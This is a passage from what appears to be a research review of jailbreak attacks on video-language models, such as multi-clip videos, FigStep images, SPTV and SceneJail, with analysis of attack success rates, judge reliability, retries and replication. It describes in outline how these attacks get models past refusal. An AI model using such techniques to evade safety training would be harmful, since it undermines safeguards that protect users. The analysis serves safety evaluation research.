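Kang and colleagues came closest to a fair comparison. They started with 1,680 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench. GPT-4o turned each request into a scene description, and a video generator made two-second clips from it. They joined four clips for each request, checked the results by hand and removed 220 that didn't represent the request or lacked variety. Each of the remaining 1,460 requests has two videos, one with the footage alone and one with the request written at the bottom, for a total of 2,920.

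They used the versions with writing to test four kinds of input on four open models:

- **Image frames:** frames from the varied clips, given as separate images.
- **Repeated text:** a still picture of the written request, shown as a video without any footage.
- **Repeated clip:** one clip played several times.
- **Varied clips:** the original video, with a different scene in each clip.

The table gives the ASR at full length, when each input has 32 frames.

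| Model | Image frames (%) | Repeated text (%) | Repeated clip (%) | Varied clips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.5 | 67.5 | 63.8 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.0 | 72.7 | 54.7 | 73.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46.7 | 64.9 | 45.3 | 65.3 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 32.8 | 39.5 | 28.4 | 50.7 |
| Average | 47.0 | 61.2 | 48.0 | 67.3 |

On all four models, varied clips had an attack success rate (ASR) 15 to 30 points higher than the same frames given as images. The gap was 12 to 17 points even with a single clip and eight frames, so it doesn't depend on having several scenes. Adding more frames as images hardly changed the ASR. These results are the best evidence that video input itself makes these models easier to attack.

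The repeated clip is also a 32-frame video, but on three of the models its ASR was 1 to 5 points lower than that of image frames. If video input reliably weakened refusal, the repeated clip should have had a higher ASR than separate images, as it did on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

Playing a clip twice instead of once lowered ASR from 72.4% to 55.3% on Qwen3-VL-8B, from 64.0% to 45.4% on InternVL3.5-8B, and from 49.9% to 28.4% on LLaVA-Video-7B. Kang and colleagues take the low ASR for repeated clips as evidence that variety makes video dangerous. But the second showing contains nothing new, so it is hard to see how a lack of variety would explain such a large drop.

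The extra frames are unlikely to be the reason, because doubling the frame rate barely changed the single-clip ASR of the two Qwen models when the request was typed. Seeing a clip restart might make a model refuse, or the repeated clips might have differed from the originals in some unreported way, such as how the text appeared.

How much the variety of clips seems to matter depends on the baseline. On Qwen3-VL-8B, four varied clips had an attack success rate 18 points higher than one clip repeated four times, but less than one point higher than the same kind of clip shown once.

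The researchers also conclude that moving video is more dangerous than static video, based on the difference between varied clips and repeated text. At full length, the difference was 11 to 13 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-Video-7B, but under half a point on the other two models. The static version had no footage related to the request, so the two versions differ in content as well as movement. Freezing each clip on one frame would have been a better control.

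In the video test, the typed prompt described the input as a video containing a single list. Kang and colleagues also don't say how they adapted this prompt for 32 separate images, each showing the same list. A prompt that didn't suit the images could lower ASR by producing confused answers.

They offer their single-frame filter as further support, since it relies on models being safer with images. The filter cut the average ASR to 17.4%, while AdaShield, an existing defence that adds a similar prompt to the full video, cut it to 29.5%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the ASR was 33.6% with the filter and 73.5% with AdaShield. But the filter did worse than AdaShield on InternVL3.5-8B, at 29.7% against 23.0%, and the two were equal on LLaVA-Video-7B.

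This comparison also favours the image, because an attack had to get past two decisions with the single-frame check but only one with AdaShield. A video that passed the check still went to the model, which could refuse it as usual.

### How close harmful inputs are to harmless ones inside the model

Wang and colleagues propose that models have more trouble detecting a harmful video than a harmful image because their internal representation of the video is closer to that of a harmless one. They sampled 160 harmful requests, ten from each of 16 topics, and had a language model write a harmless counterpart for each. They turned every request into a FigStep image and a video repeating that image.

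For each pair, they took the representations from the model's final layer and calculated the cosine similarity. They also measured how likely the model was to begin its answer to a harmful input *x* with a refusal. Wang and colleagues list eight stock openings, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and average their probabilities:

*P*(refusal) = (1/8) Σᵢ *P*(*r*ᵢ | *x*), summed over *i* = 1, …, 8,

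where *r*ᵢ is one of the openings. This is not a count of actual refusals.

Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL were both less likely to open with a refusal when given videos than when given images. The harmful and harmless inputs were also more similar to each other as videos than as images. Among videos and among images separately, this similarity was negatively correlated with the logarithm of the refusal probability.

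| Model | Still images | Repeated images as video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | −0.68 | −0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | −0.85 | −0.83 |

With 160 requests, correlations this strong are very unlikely to be due to chance. But they are slightly stronger for still images than for video, so the relationship isn't specific to video and doesn't by itself explain why the two kinds of input differ.

### Why the correlation does not establish a cause

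Similarity and refusal could be correlated because both depend on how serious the request is, even if neither affects the other. A request for unlicensed financial advice may differ from its harmless counterpart by only a few words, and models often answer both. A request to plan an attack differs much more from any harmless version, and models usually refuse it.

The choice of the final layer creates another problem. A language model chooses its next token by comparing the final-layer vector at the last position, *h*, with a vector of weights for each possible token. Leaving out any constant terms, the odds of a refusing token *a* against a compliant token *b* are

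log [*P*(*a*) / *P*(*b*)] = (*w*_a − *w*_b) · *h*.

If a harmful input has the vector *h*₁ and its harmless counterpart has *h*₂, their log odds of refusal differ by

(*w*_a − *w*_b) · (*h*₁ − *h*₂).

When *h*₁ and *h*₂ are almost the same, this difference is close to zero, so the model must refuse both inputs about equally often. Since it rarely refuses the harmless input, it will rarely refuse the harmful one either. If the representations come from the last position, high similarity at this layer may show little more than that the model is about to comply. Representations from earlier layers, before the model has determined its first token, would be more informative.

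The higher similarity for video could also come from something all videos share. Suppose the model represents a harmful image as (3, 1) and a harmless one as (3, −1). Their cosine similarity is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.80. If presenting them as videos adds (3, 0) to both, they become (6, 1) and (6, −1), and the similarity rises to (36 − 1)/37, or about 0.95. The second coordinate still separates harmful from harmless as well as before.

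This is a realistic possibility, because D'Incà and colleagues had to correct for a shared component of this kind in images. Wang and colleagues report no such correction.

A stronger test would change the representation and measure the effect on refusal. For example, researchers could calculate the average difference between video and image representations, subtract it while the model processes a harmful video, and check whether the model then refuses as often as it does for still images. The blank-image experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B used this method, but not with video.

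In SPTV, matching harmful frames to harmless ones raised ASR by only about three points, less than we would expect if similarity were the main cause of compliance. This test is rough and doesn't rule out that explanation, because the attack measures similarity with a separate image encoder instead of the target model.

Wang and colleagues also suggest that a model handles a repeated image more like a still image and so applies its image safety training. To test this, they asked the two Qwen models whether each input was an image or a video. A video of reworded frames made the answer "video" more likely and "image" less likely than a repeated image did. They report only relative changes, so a rise from 1% to 3% would look the same as one from 30% to 90%. The models' answers also don't show which safety training affected their behaviour.

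### What the two-dimensional projections leave out

Kang and colleagues took the final-layer vector at the last input position from four models and plotted these vectors in two dimensions using principal component analysis (PCA). PCA keeps only the directions along which the vectors vary most.

The researchers used 100 harmful videos that the model had refused and 100 harmless ones about travel, sport, cooking, music and gardening as reference points. They then added 100 harmful requests, each with one to four clips. On the plot, the points shifted towards the harmless videos, which the researchers attribute to variety making harm harder to detect.

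A model's representation has thousands of dimensions, and the plot leaves out most of them, so points that are close together on the plot can be far apart in the full space. Evidence of harm could remain in a direction that the plot doesn't show. A classifier trained on the full vectors would better test whether the model still separates harmful videos from harmless ones as clips are added.

The horizontal and vertical directions are also hard to interpret because the two reference groups had different prompts. The main direction of variation could reflect refusal, the wording of the prompt or the subject of the footage. As with the similarity measurements, the plotted vector also largely determines the first token, so the shift may only reflect the model's readiness to answer.

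The plots compare videos with different numbers of clips. None includes still images, so they don't show why the same frames had a higher attack success rate as video than as separate images.

The shift also doesn't match the models' behaviour very well. Kang and colleagues describe it as a general pattern across the four models, but the attack success rate for LLaVA-Video-7B rose by less than one point when the number of clips went from one to four, whether the request was typed or written in the video.

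## How attack success is measured and how well results replicate

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on which judge model labels the answers, which harmful requests the researchers use and how many attempts the attack gets. These differ so much between papers that FigStep, which shows the model a written request as an image, has an ASR of 25.7% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in one study and 84.9% in another.

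### Judge models compared with people

Liu and colleagues tested six automated judges before choosing one for *Video-SafetyBench*. They took 1,132 answers from four large models, split evenly between responses to harmful and neutral queries. Forty people with AI expertise, from students to professors, labelled the answers. At least three people judged each answer, and the majority vote determined its label.

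| Judge | Agreement with people (%) | Harmless answers flagged (%) | Harmful answers missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 76.5 | 46.4 | 0.7 |
| Beaver-Dam | 69.6 | 9.1 | 51.5 |
| HarmBench | 77.1 | 2.7 | 43.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.5 | 12.2 | 28.6 |
| GPT-4o | 88.2 | 19.7 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.4 | 18.4 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, calibrated | 91.0 | 12.3 | 5.8 |

Keyword rules look for stock refusal phrases and treat other answers as harmful, so they flagged nearly half of the harmless answers. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, missed more than a quarter of the harmful answers. GPT-4o missed very few but flagged a fifth of the harmless ones.

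If 50 of 100 answers were harmful, Llama Guard, with these error rates, would flag about 36 of them and 6 of the harmless ones, for an ASR of 42%. GPT-4o would flag about 48 and 10, for an ASR of 58%, a 16-point difference due entirely to the judge.

### A score that includes the judge's uncertainty

The calibrated judge in the last row rates each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). A language model assigns a probability to each possible rating before it picks one, and Liu and colleagues use all five probabilities instead of only the most likely rating. If *p*(*k*) is the probability of rating *k*, the score is the average rating weighted by probability:

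score = Σₖ *k* × *p*(*k*), summed over *k* = 1, …, 5.

The probabilities come from the model's raw outputs for the five ratings, *l*₁ to *l*₅, with *p*(*k*) = exp(*l*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*l*ⱼ). An answer counts as a successful attack if its score is above 2.85.

For example, suppose the judge assigns probabilities of 5%, 15%, 60%, 15% and 5% to ratings 1 to 5 for one answer. The score is 0.05 + 0.30 + 1.80 + 0.60 + 0.25 = 3.00, so the answer counts as harmful. For another answer, the probabilities are 20%, 25%, 45%, 8% and 2%. The most likely rating is still 3, but the score is 0.20 + 0.50 + 1.35 + 0.32 + 0.10 = 2.47, so it counts as harmless.

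The researchers chose the threshold by cross-validation. They divided the labelled answers into five parts, picked the best threshold on four of them, tested it on the fifth and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Compared with the uncalibrated Qwen judge, false alarms fell by about six percentage points and missed harmful answers rose by about one. The 91% agreement was measured on answers from the same four models, so it may be lower for other models or kinds of attack.

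### What happens when the judge changes

Wang and colleagues scored their main results with Llama Guard 3, then rescored some of the attacks with GPT-4o-mini. Each table cell gives the attack success rate from Llama Guard first and GPT-4o-mini second.

| Attack | Qwen2-VL-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep, still image | 31.8 / 42.9 | 25.7 / 36.1 |
| FigStep, repeated as video | 34.1 / 45.7 | 29.4 / 42.1 |
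| Reworded text (SPTV) | 44.1 / 49.4 | 37.1 / 44.0 |

SPTV still had the highest ASR with the new judge, but its lead over repeated FigStep shrank from 10.0 to 3.7 points on Qwen2-VL-7B and from 7.7 to 1.9 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. With 2,000 requests, a difference of 1.9 points between independent samples is about 1.2 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

The higher figures don't have to mean that Llama Guard missed many harmful answers. If a judge flags a share *f* of harmless answers and misses a share *m* of harmful ones, then a true ASR of *t* produces a measured ASR of

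*f* + *t*(1 − *f* − *m*).

If the judges made errors at the rates Liu and colleagues found, FigStep's true ASR would be about 23% based on Llama Guard's measured 25.7%, and about 21% based on GPT-4o's 36.1%. Both judges could therefore have overestimated how often FigStep worked. But GPT-4o-mini may make different errors from GPT-4o, and the same calculation for SPTV gives true ASRs of 42% and 32%, which don't match.

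Judges' error rates clearly vary with the answers they score. A judge that missed 28.6% of harmful answers and had a false-alarm rate of 12.2% couldn't report an ASR above 71.4%, yet Chen and colleagues report 93.7% with Llama Guard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR of 7.8% on openly harmful queries is also below the calibrated judge's false-alarm rate of 12.3%. Judges probably make fewer mistakes on plain refusals and detailed instructions than on vague answers, so error rates from one test can't reliably correct the results of another.

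### Partial and unfinished answers

Researchers also have to decide how to count an answer that gives some harmful help but leaves out important steps. Pan and colleagues label such answers separately but count them as harmful when comparing defences. With one defensive system prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave 26 complete and 106 partial harmful answers to 185 attacks. The attack success rate was 71.4% with the partial answers and would have been 14.1% without them.

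When Chen and colleagues checked their results with GPT-4o-mini, they had it rate answers from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as success. *Video-SafetyBench* uses a lower threshold, counting anything above 2.85, but the two scales aren't equivalent because the rating instructions differ.

Wang and colleagues limited answers to 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, so the judge may have seen only the beginning of some answers. A longer limit could raise the attack success rate if the harmful details came later, or lower it if the model went on to refuse.

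When ASR is low, a few disputed labels can change the conclusion. After Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to resist their attack, one judge labelled 7 of its 200 answers to one set of requests as harmful. A second judge labelled all seven as refusals, so the ASR was 3.5% or zero, depending on the judge.

### FigStep on the same model in three studies

Three teams tested FigStep on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used different requests and judges.

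| Study | Requests | Judge | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2,000 from JailBreakV-28K | Llama Guard 3 | 25.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2,000 from JailBreakV-28K | GPT-4o-mini | 36.1 |
| Pan and colleagues | 200 from JailBreakV-28K | commercial model | 42.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | 500 from SafeBench | Llama Guard 3 | 43.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | 750 from HADES | Llama Guard 3 | 63.7 |
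| Pan and colleagues | 185 from AdvBench | commercial model | 84.9 |

The choice of requests explains much of the range. Pan and colleagues ran FigStep on five sets of requests with the same model and judging method, and ASR ranged from 42.0% on JailBreakV-28K to 84.9% on AdvBench. Chen and colleagues also found a 20-point gap between their two sets. Some sets contain milder requests than others. According to Liu and colleagues, 30% of the questions in SafeBench, the FigStep question set, ask for legal, medical or financial advice, compared with 8.5% of the queries in *Video-SafetyBench*.

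When the requests and judges are similar, the results agree fairly well. On JailBreakV-28K, the two ASRs from commercial judges are 36.1% and 42.0%. The 42.0% figure is based on only 200 requests and has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Without FigStep, the model's ASR was also similar, at 4.0% in one study and 4.5% in the other.

The tests also differed in smaller ways. Wang and colleagues kept each model's default sampling settings, while the other two teams used settings that make answers nearly repeatable. All three teams say their versions of FigStep follow or reproduce the original, so the typed prompts should be similar. But each team also had to turn the requests into titles for the images, and small changes in wording might affect the models' answers.

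Comparing two attacks within each study avoids some of these problems. Here, FigStep is the still-image version in the first two studies.

| Model | Study and requests | FigStep, ASR (%) | SPTV, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Wang and colleagues, JailBreakV-28K | 31.8 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Pan and colleagues, AdvBench | 20.5 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Wang and colleagues, JailBreakV-28K | 25.7 | 37.1 |
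| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Chen and colleagues, HADES | 63.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Chen and colleagues, SafeBench | 43.4 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Pan and colleagues, AdvBench | 84.9 | 21.6 |

SPTV's advantage held up on Qwen2-VL-7B. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, FigStep did better in both later studies, by 63 points in one of them.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

SceneJail can make up to 25 attempts per request, while Chen and colleagues ran the other attacks with their original settings. SPTV and FigStep get one answer per request in the study that introduced SPTV.

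The table shows how independent retries raise the chance of at least one success.

| Success per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 72% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 93% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 99.6% |

An attack that works one time in ten would therefore reach 93% with 25 attempts (1 − 0.9²⁵), about the same as SceneJail's result. SceneJail must usually do better than 10% per attempt, though, because its successful attacks took an average of 2.5 attempts with the full request on screen, and a constant 10% rate would give an average of about eight. An average of 2.5 would fit a success rate of about 40% per attempt, but the real first-attempt rate could be higher or lower because a few difficult requests can raise the average a lot.

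Chen and colleagues also measured success with smaller limits on HADES, allowing one to five scenes with up to five prompts each.

| Maximum attempts | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, ASR (%) | Qwen3-VL-32B, ASR (%) | InternVL3.5-38B, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85.9 | 78.3 | 70.5 |
| 10 | 92.9 | 89.9 | 84.5 |
| 15 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 89.6 |
| 25 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

On the two Qwen models, SceneJail beat every other attack even when limited to five attempts. With the same limit on InternVL3.5-38B, its attack success rate was 70.5%, lower than that of all five other attacks, including an ordinary FigStep image (74.8%) and SPTV (81.1%). SceneJail led on that model only when it was allowed more attempts.

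Searching also makes false positives more likely, because the attack stops as soon as the judge labels an answer harmful. At a false-positive rate of 12.2%, and assuming independent errors, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear jailbroken within 25 attempts 96% of the time.

Human review suggests that this wasn't a major problem for SceneJail. Annotators reviewed 300 answers that SceneJail elicited from three models with the full request on screen. They judged 91.0% harmful, while Llama Guard judged 94.3% harmful and GPT-4o-mini 89.0%. The review covered only SceneJail's answers, so it doesn't show whether Llama Guard was equally accurate for the attacks SceneJail was compared with.

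### SceneJail's 93.7% and the 8.7% reconstruction

Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate (ASR) of 93.7% for SceneJail on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with HADES requests. Pan and colleagues got 8.7% on the same model with AdvBench requests, but they tested an approximate reconstruction of SceneJail, as they did with TempJail, and call the result a lower bound.

The reconstruction did better on two other sets of requests, reaching 17.0% and 20.5%, but stayed far below the original result. The judge is also unlikely to explain the gap, because people and GPT-4o-mini largely confirmed the high rate in the original study.

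Retries could explain much more of the gap. If the reconstruction made one attempt per request and the original attack had the same 8.7% chance each time, 25 independent attempts would bring the ASR to about 90%. But successful attacks would then average nearly nine attempts, whereas the original averaged 2.6 on this model. So the original scenes and prompts must have succeeded more often per attempt, at least for most requests.

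The original result was stable in the team's own tests. On the three larger models from the table above, processing the requests in five different orders changed ASR by less than 0.7 points. ASR also stayed above 90% when the team switched to other video generators or language models. Another team would still need to run the original method to show whether the result replicates.

### VideoJail and multi-clip videos in later studies

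VideoJail has a main version and a jigsaw version, and reports that give both the same name can make the results look contradictory.

| Version | Study | Model or requests | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | Hu and colleagues | LLaVA-Video | 96.5 |
| Main | Hu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL | 96.0 |
| Main | Chen and colleagues | eight newer models, HADES | 23.7 to 84.0 |
| Main | Chen and colleagues | eight newer models, SafeBench | 19.8 to 56.2 |
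| Jigsaw | Hu and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92.1 |
| Jigsaw | Wang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.1 |
| Jigsaw | Wang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.1 |

VideoJail's 96.0% success rate on Qwen2-VL is for the main attack, while the later 2.1% is for the jigsaw version, so the difference doesn't show that the attack's success collapsed. None of the later ASRs in the table is for the same model and version of the attack as an original result, so they neither confirm nor refute the original results. But they show that the original rates above 90% don't carry over to most newer models.

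VideoJail shares all four of its authors with *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding*, which ranked 23 models. The benchmark measures refusal, toxicity and response quality as rated by a language model, so its scores can't be compared directly with the original attack success rates.

Kang and colleagues' original study of the multi-clip attack and a later study by Chen and colleagues tested three of the same models. With the request written in the video, Kang and colleagues reported success rates of 80.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 73.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 65.3% for InternVL3.5-8B. When Chen and colleagues reran the attack on HADES, the rates were 46.0%, 57.7% and 75.7%, respectively. The attack still often worked, but the order of the models was reversed. The two studies used different requests, so it isn't clear whether the models' relative safety depends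 on the subject of the request or the rerun differed in some other way.

### Tested models and current models

By December 2026, the leading public models included GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. None of them appears in these attack studies.

| Study | Newest commercial models tested |
|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
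| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3-VL-Plus |
| Pan and colleagues | none |

Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, is the newest Google model in the table, and GPT-5 dates from 2025. Several of the other models are small, inexpensive versions, which may behave differently from a company's strongest model. The last four studies in the table include no Claude models, although Claude models had the lowest ASRs in *Video-SafetyBench*.

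Results can differ even when two teams test the same recent model. Zhou and colleagues report that their subtitle attack averaged 92% on Gemini 3.5 Flash across two sets of requests. It beat the strongest of four other attacks by 18 points, so that attack must have averaged about 74%. In the SceneJail study, no competing attack exceeded 35.3% on the same model. The studies shared only one set of requests, HADES. But even if the other attack had succeeded every time on the second set, it would have needed about 48% on HADES to average 74%, which is still above 35.3%.

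Newer models do not always resist these attacks better. In the SceneJail study, the ASR of a FigStep image on HADES was 63.7% against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and only 20.9% against the newer Qwen3-VL-8B. But SPTV's ASR rose from 57.3% to 70.9%, and SceneJail's was almost the same for both models, at 93.7% and 93.6%.
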